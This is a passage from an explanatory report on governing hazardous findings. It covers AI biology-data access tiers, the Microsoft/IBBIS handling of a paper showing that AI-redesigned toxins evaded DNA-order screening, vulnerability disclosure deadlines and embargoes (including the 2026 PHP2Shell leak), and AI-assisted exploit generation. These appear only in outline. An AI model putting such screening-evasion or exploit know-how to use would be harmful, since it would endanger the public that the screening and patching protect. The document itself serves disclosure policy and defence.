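But these experiments concern sequences and proteins, which are at level 1 and mostly public already. They do not test the proposal's most important claim, which is about how much more a model gains from measurements of what mutations do. The case for levels 3 and 4 depends on that claim. Bloomfield and colleagues ask for experiments that add and remove particular kinds of data, and someone should run these before Congress builds an expensive system that depends on the results.

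The National Academies are more sceptical about restricting training data. They argue that nobody can identify in advance which records to remove so that a model can't predict, say, greater virulence but can still make useful predictions. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. ESM3 and Evo 2 support part of this argument, because both lost ability across a broad range of virus work, including some that vaccine designers would want. The five levels are an attempt to restrict a narrower set of data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity that supports tiered access to data, says it is still unclear how broad the limits would need to be.

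### Would the controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026), a University of Virginia blogger who admires the proposal asks how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose their vaccine candidates before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under level 3 or 4 of the proposal.

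Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the problem and want governments to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. They suggest in *Science* that expert panels could make such exceptions. The blogger replies that a panel would find this hardest in the first weeks of an outbreak, because its members might not have met yet and would have to judge an outbreak whose size nobody knew.

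The objection is weaker for the genome than for the later experiments. A bare sequence would be at level 1, where a researcher might need only an account and a logged download. Scientists have shared enormous numbers of sequences on similar terms through GISAID during a pandemic. Level 3 requires approval for each use, which could have delayed vaccine developers by months if approval took as long as it does with some NIH committees.

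An automatic exception would deal with much of this. For example, governments could suspend the controls as soon as a health agency reported an unfamiliar virus spreading among people, and let the panel decide afterwards whether to restore them. Restoring them would protect only later data, because nobody can recall what people have already downloaded. The exception would permanently release some of the most detailed data on viruses newly known to be capable of causing an epidemic. That would clearly have been worth it with COVID-19, but the choice would be harder with a small outbreak that ended by itself.

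### How Microsoft and IBBIS released a sensitive paper

The data levels are still a proposal. A smaller scheme has operated since October 2025, when *Science* published a paper on a weakness in the screening of DNA orders.

Companies that make DNA for laboratories check their customers and use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, were preparing a case study for a workshop when they found that AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the screening software missed nearly all the new versions. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reports that a White House biosecurity official read the draft and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it.

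The two scientists kept the finding quiet while they worked with screening companies on a repair. They later widened the test to 72 proteins. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's summary of the work, reports that the updated software was much better at detecting the redesigned proteins most likely to still work. Nobody had made the proteins, so nobody knew how many would be toxic. Around July 2024, the team told a consortium of more than 40 DNA companies and other organisations about the flaw and the repair together.

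In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that the main screening systems had a fix within a week or two and that the team wrote a paper within a month. They then spent between a year and a half and two years working out how to release it. Some government agencies and biosecurity experts advised them to publish everything so that other people could build defences, while others wanted the details kept secret.

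The first version of the paper left out the sensitive parts and explained why. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected it because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz says in the podcast only that the referees asked for some of the missing details. Both accounts show the conflict between repeatability and safety that the 2003 editors' statement left unresolved.

The researchers solved this by giving the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which agreed to hold it and decide who could have it. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the paper, says they asked whether publishing each item would make an attacker's work any easier, given what was already public. Much of the material would not, so the published paper includes a good deal that an earlier public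 draft had left out.

The rest is divided into three tiers by hazard. The lowest tier contains the redesigned protein sequences. The middle tier adds a record of whether the screening software caught each one, which would save an attacker more work. The highest tier contains the code that produced the sequences.

A scientist who wants the restricted material applies to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian says the rules are meant to identify the few people who should not have the material, and that most applicants with a recognisable institution and a reason should get it. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply, which makes it more open than many of the NIH committees that scientists complained about.

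Successful applicants sign an agreement that is tailored to the material they will receive and includes a promise not to disclose it. The scheme also provides for declassifying material once the risk has fallen, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely. Horvitz took the idea from a long-running study of AI at Stanford University.

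### What this solved that redaction had not

The plan to redact the H5N1 papers had no one to decide who could see the withheld parts. Here, IBBIS decides who gets access, and *Science* accepted the arrangement before it published. The journal's editors did not have to handle requests themselves, and scientists abroad do not have to ask the US government for access.

The scheme also settles questions that the botulinum redaction left open, such as who keeps the data and how the secrecy can end. A sceptic can apply for the sequences and code and look for mistakes straight away. This is close to Paul Keim's suggestion of a third party with no stake in the research.

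IBBIS is not fully independent, because Alexanian helped write the paper and Microsoft paid for the scheme. The expert committee may be independent enough in practice, but an applicant it refused for wanting to challenge the paper would have reason to doubt that. Confidentiality agreements also cannot stop someone determined to leak the data.

The authors also had advantages that the flu researchers lacked. They wanted the restrictions, and the companies that most needed the information had it long before the paper was published. A fix already existed, so withholding the details left few defenders worse off. A committee for the H5N1 papers would have had to vet far more applicants, and quickly.

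The arrangement has at least been used again. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), written mostly by people who had worked on the *Science* paper, also withheld its supplementary data as a possible information hazard and directed readers to IBBIS. Alexanian says other researchers with hazardous data have discussed using a similar process, and they should be able to set one up in much less than the year and a half the first one took.

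## How security researchers time the release of vulnerabilities

Horvitz and Wittmann told the DNA companies about the flaw in their screening software long before telling the public. They followed computer security's custom of coordinated disclosure. Most security researchers accept that a product's maker should hear about a flaw first, but they disagree about how long to wait before publishing and who else should know in the meantime.

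### One flaw from report to publication

Suppose a researcher at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, discovers that an outsider could take over a program that hospitals use to exchange X-rays. The researcher reports the problem to the program's maker on 1 June 2026.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 0 | The researcher reports the flaw privately |
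| 2 June | 1 | The maker acknowledges the report |
| 8 June | 7 | Project Zero names the maker, the product and the deadline in public, without describing the flaw |
| 15 June | 14 | The maker's engineers reproduce the problem and reserve a public identifier for it |
| 11 August | 71 | The maker releases a patch and an advisory, and the identifier becomes public |
| 30 August | 90 | The deadline would have expired |
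| 10 September | 101 | The researcher publishes the technical details |

The acknowledgement matters because a researcher who hears nothing may assume the maker is ignoring the report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises developers to reply quickly, even if they have nothing to say yet, and to promise only a timetable they can keep. The foundation pays people to work on PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites.

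Confirming the flaw takes time because many reports are wrong. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict. From July to mid-October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

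The identifier is a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. Hospitals learn from the advisory which versions are vulnerable, how serious the flaw is and what to install.

Google's Project Zero gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw it reports to them. If the patch arrives in time, the team waits 30 days after its release before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it (Willis, 2021). If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details even though no patch is available, but a maker who has nearly finished can ask for up to 14 more days. The deadline is only seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

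The notice on 8 June is a newer step, which Willis (2025) announced as a trial. It is partly meant to alert companies that build the affected program into their own products. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about it in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*.

Other organisations use different deadlines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates between researchers and makers. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a deadline of 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. By default, CERT/CC would have published the hospital flaw on 16 July, almost four weeks before the patch, but it negotiates dates with makers and would probably have agreed to wait. VulnCheck, a security company, allows 120 days with no extensions, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* treats any published patch as a public disclosure.

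### Why researchers set deadlines

A software maker that knows about a secret flaw has little reason to fix it quickly, because its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. In the 1990s some researchers responded with *full disclosure*, publishing all the details of a flaw immediately on open mailing lists. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaw, that users could at least switch off the vulnerable program, and that publicity would embarrass the maker into fixing it. Opponents replied that most attackers could not have found the flaw themselves. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, criticized the practice as "information anarchy".

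Coordination with a deadline is a compromise that annoyed people on both sides. When CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that the delay helped attackers, who "don't need 45 days". He conceded, though, that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy everyone.

There is reasonable evidence that the threat of publication gets software makers to fix flaws sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Security Magazine reported in 2020 that 97.7% of the flaws Google's Project Zero sent to makers were fixed within 90 days, though makers may respond less readily to an unknown researcher than to Google. Neither figure shows that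 a 90-day deadline works better than one of 45 or 120 days.

When to release a vulnerability depends heavily on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the annual figure at 15% to 20%. If discoveries come at a steady rate, the chance of a second discovery within 90 days is about 1.4% using RAND's figure and 4% to 5% using the other, so waiting three months appears to add little risk.

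Both estimates come from a time when people, rather than AI, searched for flaws. In August 2026, two organisations using AI reported the same underlying flaw in PHP on the same day. One coincidence is not enough to estimate a rate, but it is what one would expect when several teams use similar models to search the same important program. Faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten deadlines, but maintainers also have many more reports to check because of AI, so there is a case for giving them more time.

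### Embargo lists for open-source software

A company that sells software can write a patch and send it to customers itself, but open-source software often reaches users through many distributors. Linux, for example, comes in distributions such as Debian and Red Hat, whose developers build and test their own packages. If one distribution releases a patch first, attackers can study it while users of the others are still exposed.

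Distributors therefore agree to an *embargo*, a period in which they know about the flaw and prepare their packages in secret. Openwall, a security project, hosts linux-distros, the main private mailing list for Linux. It allows embargoes of up to 14 days, but its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* asks for less than seven where possible and treats one day as a reasonable minimum.

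To join, a distributor must meet criteria that Openwall (2017) proposed for public comment. It must actively maintain an operating system and have users outside its own organisation. It also needs a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. This last rule exists because giving a slow distributor advance notice adds to the risk of a leak and barely helps its users.

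Someone must also vouch for the people who will read the messages. Members share the work of running the list, including publishing statistics on how long embargoes last. They may use what they learn to prepare fixes for their users, but they may use it to protect their own systems early only in rare cases. Under these rules, membership depends on a distributor's past conduct, which is better evidence of reliability than a job title or an email address.

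The 14-day limit can conflict with the timetable of the people writing the fix. The security team for the kernel, the core of Linux, counts any embargo from the day a fix exists, while linux-distros counts from the first message to the list, according to documentation on Patchew. Someone who writes to the list too early could use up the whole embargo before a fix exists. Openwall therefore tells people reporting vulnerabilities to go to the kernel team first and wait for the fix.

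Kernel developers also work in public, so a fix may be visible to everyone before distributors have announced the flaw. Members of the oss-sec mailing list considered allowing an "embargo" on flaws whose fixes are already public. One objection was that this would leave most Linux users exposed to attackers who can recognise a security fix.

### How quickly attackers follow a patch

The same problem affects every patch, because attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, tracks the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation. Its *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) reported that this fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* put the 2025 figure at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch.

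An average can be negative only if it includes flaws that attackers exploited before there was a patch, so the fall partly reflects more of these early attacks. It does not mean that attackers now turn patches into exploits instantly. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* has a clearer figure. Of the flaws that VulnCheck first learned in 2025 were being exploited, nearly 29% had been attacked on or before the day their CVE record was published.

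AI has made it much cheaper to turn a published flaw into a working attack. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes a system of AI agents that reproduced 428 of 841 published flaws (51%) for an average of $2.77 each. The system used models from 2025, so the current success rate is probably higher. A working demonstration is easier to produce than a reliable attack on a stranger's server, but even the demonstration used to require scarce expertise.

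Defenders have not sped up to match. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Project Zero's extra 30 days would cover only a third of that time. The delay also protects users less if a model can work out most of the withheld details from the patch.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

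In October 2026 a leak tested an embargo that covered a large part of the web. Two flaws in PHP, known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run their own code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the first signs of one vulnerability to 2024. A developer noticed the problem while fixing something else, but nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it. Each proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

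No outside researcher had reported the problem in 2024, so the team had no deadline to meet. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz found another route of attack two weeks later. The repair became the foundation's top priority, and the developers scheduled the release for 22 October, 72 days after the first reports. Outside pressure clearly helped, but so did proof that the danger was real. CERT/CC's standard deadline would have expired on 25 September, before the developers were ready to release the fix.

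PHP needed an embargo because its fixes take longer to reach web servers than browser updates take to reach laptops. Barnes (2026) discusses the reasons with one of the engineers in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. Close to 100 vendors knew about the flaws and were preparing.

The two secret CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) traces them to a post on the forum Hacker News. The post also gave the supposed severity and the range of vulnerable versions, but not the technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the person who posted it had not known about the restrictions.

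The PHP team brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October and reserved the right to release sooner if the details became public or attacks began. British and EU cybersecurity agencies told organisations to prepare. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

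Chainguard, a company that distributes secured versions of open-source software, published repaired versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours before the new time. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that much of the information was already public, that other vendors had confirmed attacks, and that the flaw had been alarmingly easy to find. On 16 October, one of the original researchers had told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard's staff gave an AI model a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP, and the model found the same one.

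Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, answered that nobody had confirmed a successful attack, only probing, and that Chainguard had acted without consulting the PHP team. Evidence from Amazon makes both accounts plausible. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone using an anonymous connection tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October. More attempts followed from about 02:00 UTC on the 21st, before Chainguard's release. Amazon could not tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether any attempt would have worked on a real system.

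Barnes thinks Chainguard was wrong to release early, because someone is always probing and no embargo would last if probing were enough reason to end it. That seems right. The early release protected Chainguard's users for six hours, but it also let attackers study the repaired version while other distributors were still packaging theirs. This is another example of the unilateralist's curse. If each of 100 vendors has an independent 1% chance of releasing early, the chance that at least one does is 63%. An embargo of that size needs one body with the authority to end it, and members who accept its decision.

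Chainguard's overnight discovery also raises doubts about Project Zero's early notices, which name the affected product. Naming it seems harmless if an expert would still need months to find the flaw, but Chainguard had little more than the product's name. However, its hint came from someone who knew that the flaw was serious.

The embargo largely worked despite the leak. The patches came out only 23 hours after the numbers began to circulate because people had already been working on them for ten weeks. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large numbers of attacks began soon afterwards and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

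Within days, a researcher's decoy servers recorded a successful attack. On 25 October the security company Dream found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, some of them in a system linked to the US government. These breaches were serious, but few compared with the number of websites at risk. Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacks. This was partly luck, because the attack seems to have been less reliable on busy servers than in tests.

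Two days after the October patches, somebody disclosed another serious PHP flaw before a fix existed. This time the developers did not release an emergency fix (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). Users had to wait until 19 November for updates that were expected to fix it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Seven critical fixes came out that day, including one that completed an October fix that had not fully worked (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

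### Cryptographic weaknesses that nobody can patch quickly

Even the PHP developers needed only ten weeks to fix the problem once they knew how serious it was. A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, can take far longer to repair.

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*, adds that the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies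 had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

A 90-day deadline starting that day would expire on 5 March 2027. Whether that would be long enough depends on what the companies found. A program's maker can patch a weakness in it, but no single maker can fix a widely used algorithm, because it is built into browsers, bank cards, chips and official standards around the world. Cryptographers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, an algorithm for checking that data is unaltered, was weaker than it should be, but the US standards agency has given federal bodies until the end of 2030 to stop using it.

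Replacing an algorithm also does not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored. If the weakness makes those messages readable, publishing it could permanently expose years of secrets. CERT/CC's policy allows for part of this problem by listing flaws that require a change to an established standard among its reasons to depart from 45 days.

Publishing a vulnerability is easier when a replacement for the affected system is already in use. Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption that uses 1024-bit keys. Anyone still using such keys could move to the longer ones that have been standard for years.

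Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She favours careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She argues that a pause at two American companies would therefore give their rivals time to catch up and delay work on replacements.

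In the 1970s, IBM discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers while designing an encryption standard for the US government. It kept the method secret at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until about 1990. The secrecy did little harm to users of the standard, because IBM had designed the cipher to resist the attack.

But very few people outside government studied cryptography in the 1970s, whereas thousands do now, many with access to AI. The PHP flaws also show how quickly separate teams can reach the same result. Goldwasser's argument therefore looks stronger than the precedent. It is an argument against pausing research, and is compatible with keeping a particular attack secret while people build a replacement for the system it breaks.

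It also matters who sees the findings during that time. The NSA helps protect American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so it could gain from a weakness that stays secret. The people who maintain the standards need the details, and someone independent of both the NSA and the companies should help decide when the secrecy ends.

### Laws that require reports to governments

OpenAI and Anthropic went to the government before the public knew of the weaknesses. Makers of ordinary software increasingly have to do the same.

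The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) set its reporting duties to begin on 11 September 2026. A company that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another way to reduce the risk. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. National teams normally share them with counterparts in other countries where people use the product, but can delay this for security reasons.

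The duty to report applies only if there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. A company that had seen only failed probing, of the kind Adermann described, would have no duty to report until an attack succeeded.

China's rules go further. Since September 2021, they have required companies to tell the industry ministry about a flaw in their products within two days of learning of it, even if no one is exploiting it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix, and may not share an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the maker. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in Linux could tell its developers, but would apparently risk breaking the law by reporting it to an embargo list with foreign members.

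An early case showed that officials meant to enforce reporting. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. The engineer followed the ordinary standards of coordinated disclosure and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program. The ministry still suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

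Critics object that mandatory reports give governments a stockpile of unpatched flaws, which spies could use and hackers could steal in a single break-in. In October 2023 dozens of security specialists made this case against the draft EU law in an open letter. They asked lawmakers to forbid agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attacks, and to require reports only after a fix was available. The final law kept the 24-hour warning.

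The objection is strongest against China. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how reports to the ministry can reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. In its *Digital Defense Report* (2022), Microsoft said that Chinese state hackers had used more previously unknown flaws in the first full year of the rules, and that the rules were a likely reason. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not show that any particular attack began with a mandatory report.

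The EU collects reports of fewer flaws, and at least one attacker already knows about each one, so an early warning can help defenders more than it helps a spy. But until a patch is out, each additional office that receives the warning adds to the risk of a leak, and 27 countries have a response team.

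## Trusted groups and conferences in computer security

A response team that receives an early warning of an attack needs to know whom it may tell. Security teams usually settle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that senders put on messages to limit how far recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard and published the current version in August 2022.

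### One warning under each label

Suppose a hospital's security analyst discovers that intruders are getting in through the program the hospital uses to exchange X-rays. The analyst warns the health sector's information sharing and analysis centre, a group that hospitals join to hear about attacks on one another. Another member hospital receives the warning and wants to tell the outside company that monitors its network. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The answers about the centre and the contractor come from the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

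| Label | Who may have the warning | May the centre's managers send it to members? | May a member send it to its security contractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | No | No |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Only with the analyst's permission | Only with the analyst's permission |
| TLP:AMBER | People who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Yes | Only with the analyst's permission |
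| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's professional community, but not through public channels | Yes | Yes |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Yes | Yes |

Under TLP:AMBER, a contractor that receives the warning may tell the hospitals it protects, because they are its clients, but a hospital may not tell its contractor. CISA explains that if it could, the contractor could inform all its other clients, who could inform their own contractors, until AMBER was no stricter than GREEN. That reason is sound, but a small hospital with no security staff can do little with a warning it can't share with the people who run its defences. The analyst can avoid the problem by adding a sentence that lets members tell their contractors but forbids the contractors to use the information for anyone else.

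TLP labels depend on trust, because they are not legally binding and a recipient can forward a RED email as easily as any other. Someone who does so may stop receiving warnings from colleagues, and may break a separate confidentiality agreement. The defaults also allow fairly wide sharing. People at a meeting should treat a remark as CLEAR if the speaker gives no label, and GREEN covers everyone who works in cyber defence unless the sender names a narrower community.

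### Sponsors, vouching and expulsion

Because the labels depend on the recipients, closed groups choose their members carefully. To become a full member of FIRST, a response team needs two members to sponsor it, and a sponsor visits its offices. Ops-Trust, a community for people who deal with attacks on the internet's infrastructure, admits individuals whom members have nominated and vouched for. Industry centres mostly admit companies, so they check the employer and rely on it to choose suitable staff and to report when someone leaves.

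A person who vouches for a colleague puts their own reputation at risk, and may have watched that colleague handle secrets for years, which no records search can match. But vouching favours people who already know members, so a capable newcomer, or a researcher in a country with few security firms, may struggle to find a sponsor.

Colleagues and employers can also be wrong about whom to trust. In 2025 American prosecutors charged an incident-response manager at one security company and a ransomware negotiator at another with carrying out ransomware attacks. Both men pleaded guilty. A group that checked applicants' employers would have counted both jobs in their favour.

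Groups can expel members who break the rules, though some of the best-known removals were unrelated to leaks. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Such decisions make it harder to stop attacks, because a team in Paris that traces an attack to a server in Moscow may need someone there to switch it off.

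### How defenders exchange malware

Defenders share malicious programs as well as warnings, because an antivirus company needs to study a sample before it can be confident that its product blocks the program. In the early 1990s, when few people did this work, researchers gave samples to colleagues they knew personally, often through an invitation-only group called CARO. Antivirus companies now exchange samples automatically and in bulk. They commonly lock each one in an archive with a password that everyone in the trade knows. The password prevents people from running the program by accident but doesn't keep it secret.

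VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, has largely opened up this exchange. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, and dozens of antivirus products scan it. The companies that make those products receive samples, and paying customers can download files too.

Sharing a malware sample reveals less than publishing a new flaw, since at least one attacker already has the program, although other criminals might reuse it. When samples are shared widely, attackers can also check whether anyone has found their program, and a file may contain its owner's private information. In 2023 a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of about 5,600 of the service's customers, including people at intelligence agencies.

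### Microsoft's early warnings

Security companies can protect customers sooner if they hear about a flaw before the patch comes out. Since 2008 Microsoft has given selected companies this advance notice through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). shirohardware's *Microsoft reportedly cuts China's early access to bug disclosures, PoC exploit code* (2025) reports that members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get details two weeks before the monthly patches. Microsoft has also supplied proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of the flaw, which members can use to test whether their products detect an attack.

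In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. They compromised dozens of government agencies and companies, according to *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft notified MAPP members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Microsoft released the patches the next day.

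Microsoft investigated whether there had been a leak. In July it restricted members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, according to a spokesperson cited in Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Microsoft announced the change in August but did not say it had found a leak.

The suspicion that a member leaked the details rested mainly on the timing. Some experts thought a rogue member was the most likely explanation, while Beijing denied involvement in the attacks. But a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin on 16 May, so others already knew it had flaws to find. If someone had found the flaws independently and started attacking on a random day between the contest and the patch, the chance of starting after the first MAPP notice would have been about one in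 four (14 days out of 53), so the timing is suggestive but far from conclusive.

A leak would also explain only the earliest attempts. The mass attacks began around 18 July. By then, anyone could study the patches, and attackers had found that the patches did not fully close the flaws.

Moneyoval's *Microsoft blocks Chinese companies after SharePoint hack leak* calls the SharePoint leak the third major MAPP breach involving Chinese participants since 2012. Only the first is established. Microsoft removed Hangzhou DPtech Technologies in 2012 for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. The SharePoint leak is only suspected, as is the second breach, a leak before the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers.

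About a dozen Chinese companies belong to MAPP. Under the new rules, Microsoft gives them a general written description when it releases a patch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. They no longer get the demonstration code or a head start, so their customers will probably wait longer for protection.

Microsoft's rule sorts members by the laws they are subject to, regardless of their conduct. This is defensible, since an honest company may be unable to refuse its government. But China's two-day reporting rule covers flaws in a company's own products, so it does not clearly require a security firm to report a flaw in Microsoft's. Some Chinese participants have a more direct route to the government, because they also contribute to a vulnerability database overseen by the Ministry of State Security, as Moneyoval notes. Read literally, Microsoft's wording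 might now also cover the European Union because of the Cyber Resilience Act, though Microsoft was plainly thinking of China.

### How Black Hat and DEF CON choose talks

Conferences release hazardous findings to anyone who buys a ticket, and often to everyone else soon afterwards. Jeff Moss founded the two best known, Black Hat and DEF CON, which take place in Las Vegas every summer. Black Hat caters more to corporate security staff, while DEF CON is cheaper and its organizers see it as a gathering of hackers.

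Nearly 70 people reviewed proposals for Black Hat's 2021 Las Vegas conference. According to Black Hat's *Briefings Call for Papers* (2021), they looked for originality, expertise and accuracy, and gave priority to new research, tools and vulnerabilities. Price (2017), in *New Year wish list of an Infosec Conference Content Reviewer*, estimated that reviewers have five to ten minutes for each proposal, with 100 to 200 proposals per event.

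DEF CON's reviewers spend more time and argue more. In 2018 the board had 16 general reviewers and six specialists, all volunteers. They could see one another's votes, and they could see who had sent a proposal unless the submitter chose to be anonymous. Highwiz (2018), in *A Look Into the DEF CON CFP Review Board*, estimated that a general reviewer worked about 280 hours. Jericho (2018), another reviewer, counted 551 submissions that year, so a general reviewer had about half an hour for each. The board accepted 107 of them.

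None of these accounts mentions weighing how much harm a talk could do, which is the main question for a journal's biosecurity reviewers. The conferences rely mostly on speakers to have addressed the potential harm by telling the vendor about the flaw before the talk.

For its December 2026 conference in London, Black Hat asks submitters whether their research reveals a new vulnerability and, if so, when they told the vendor and whether there is a patch. It strongly supports coordinated disclosure, but its submission guide does not make this a condition of acceptance. DEF CON has long expressed a similar preference. In its 2007 call for talks, *DEF CON One Five CfP in effect!*, Moss, writing under his hacker name, The Dark Tangent, asked for previously unknown attacks "with responsible disclosure". MEACS's *Call for Speakers*, for a set of talks at DEF CON in 2026, lists responsible disclosure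 among its review criteria.

Telling the vendor does not always lead to a fix. In an appendix to DEF CON's 2024 *Hackers' Almanack*, the security specialist Adam Shostack describes a researcher who found that an insurer's website displayed people's full social security numbers. The researcher told the insurer and the state insurance commissioner, but months later the problems remained. Shostack leaves open whether the researcher should have gone to the press, which might have forced a repair but might equally have brought thieves to the site before the repair was made.

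### Why conferences accept demonstrations and tools

A vendor may dismiss a written report as theoretical, but a live demonstration before a room full of specialists is harder to dismiss. Black Hat therefore asks submitters what they will show the audience to prove their findings. This also helps reviewers, who can hardly test a claim themselves in ten minutes.

Many speakers also release software. Submitters promised a new tool in 173 of the 551 DEF CON submissions in 2018, and an exploit in 77. Price calls tools that speakers give away "gold". Black Hat scheduled more than 80 tool demonstrations and over 100 talks for its 2026 Las Vegas conference. Defenders can use such tools to check whether their own systems are vulnerable, without first reproducing the research.

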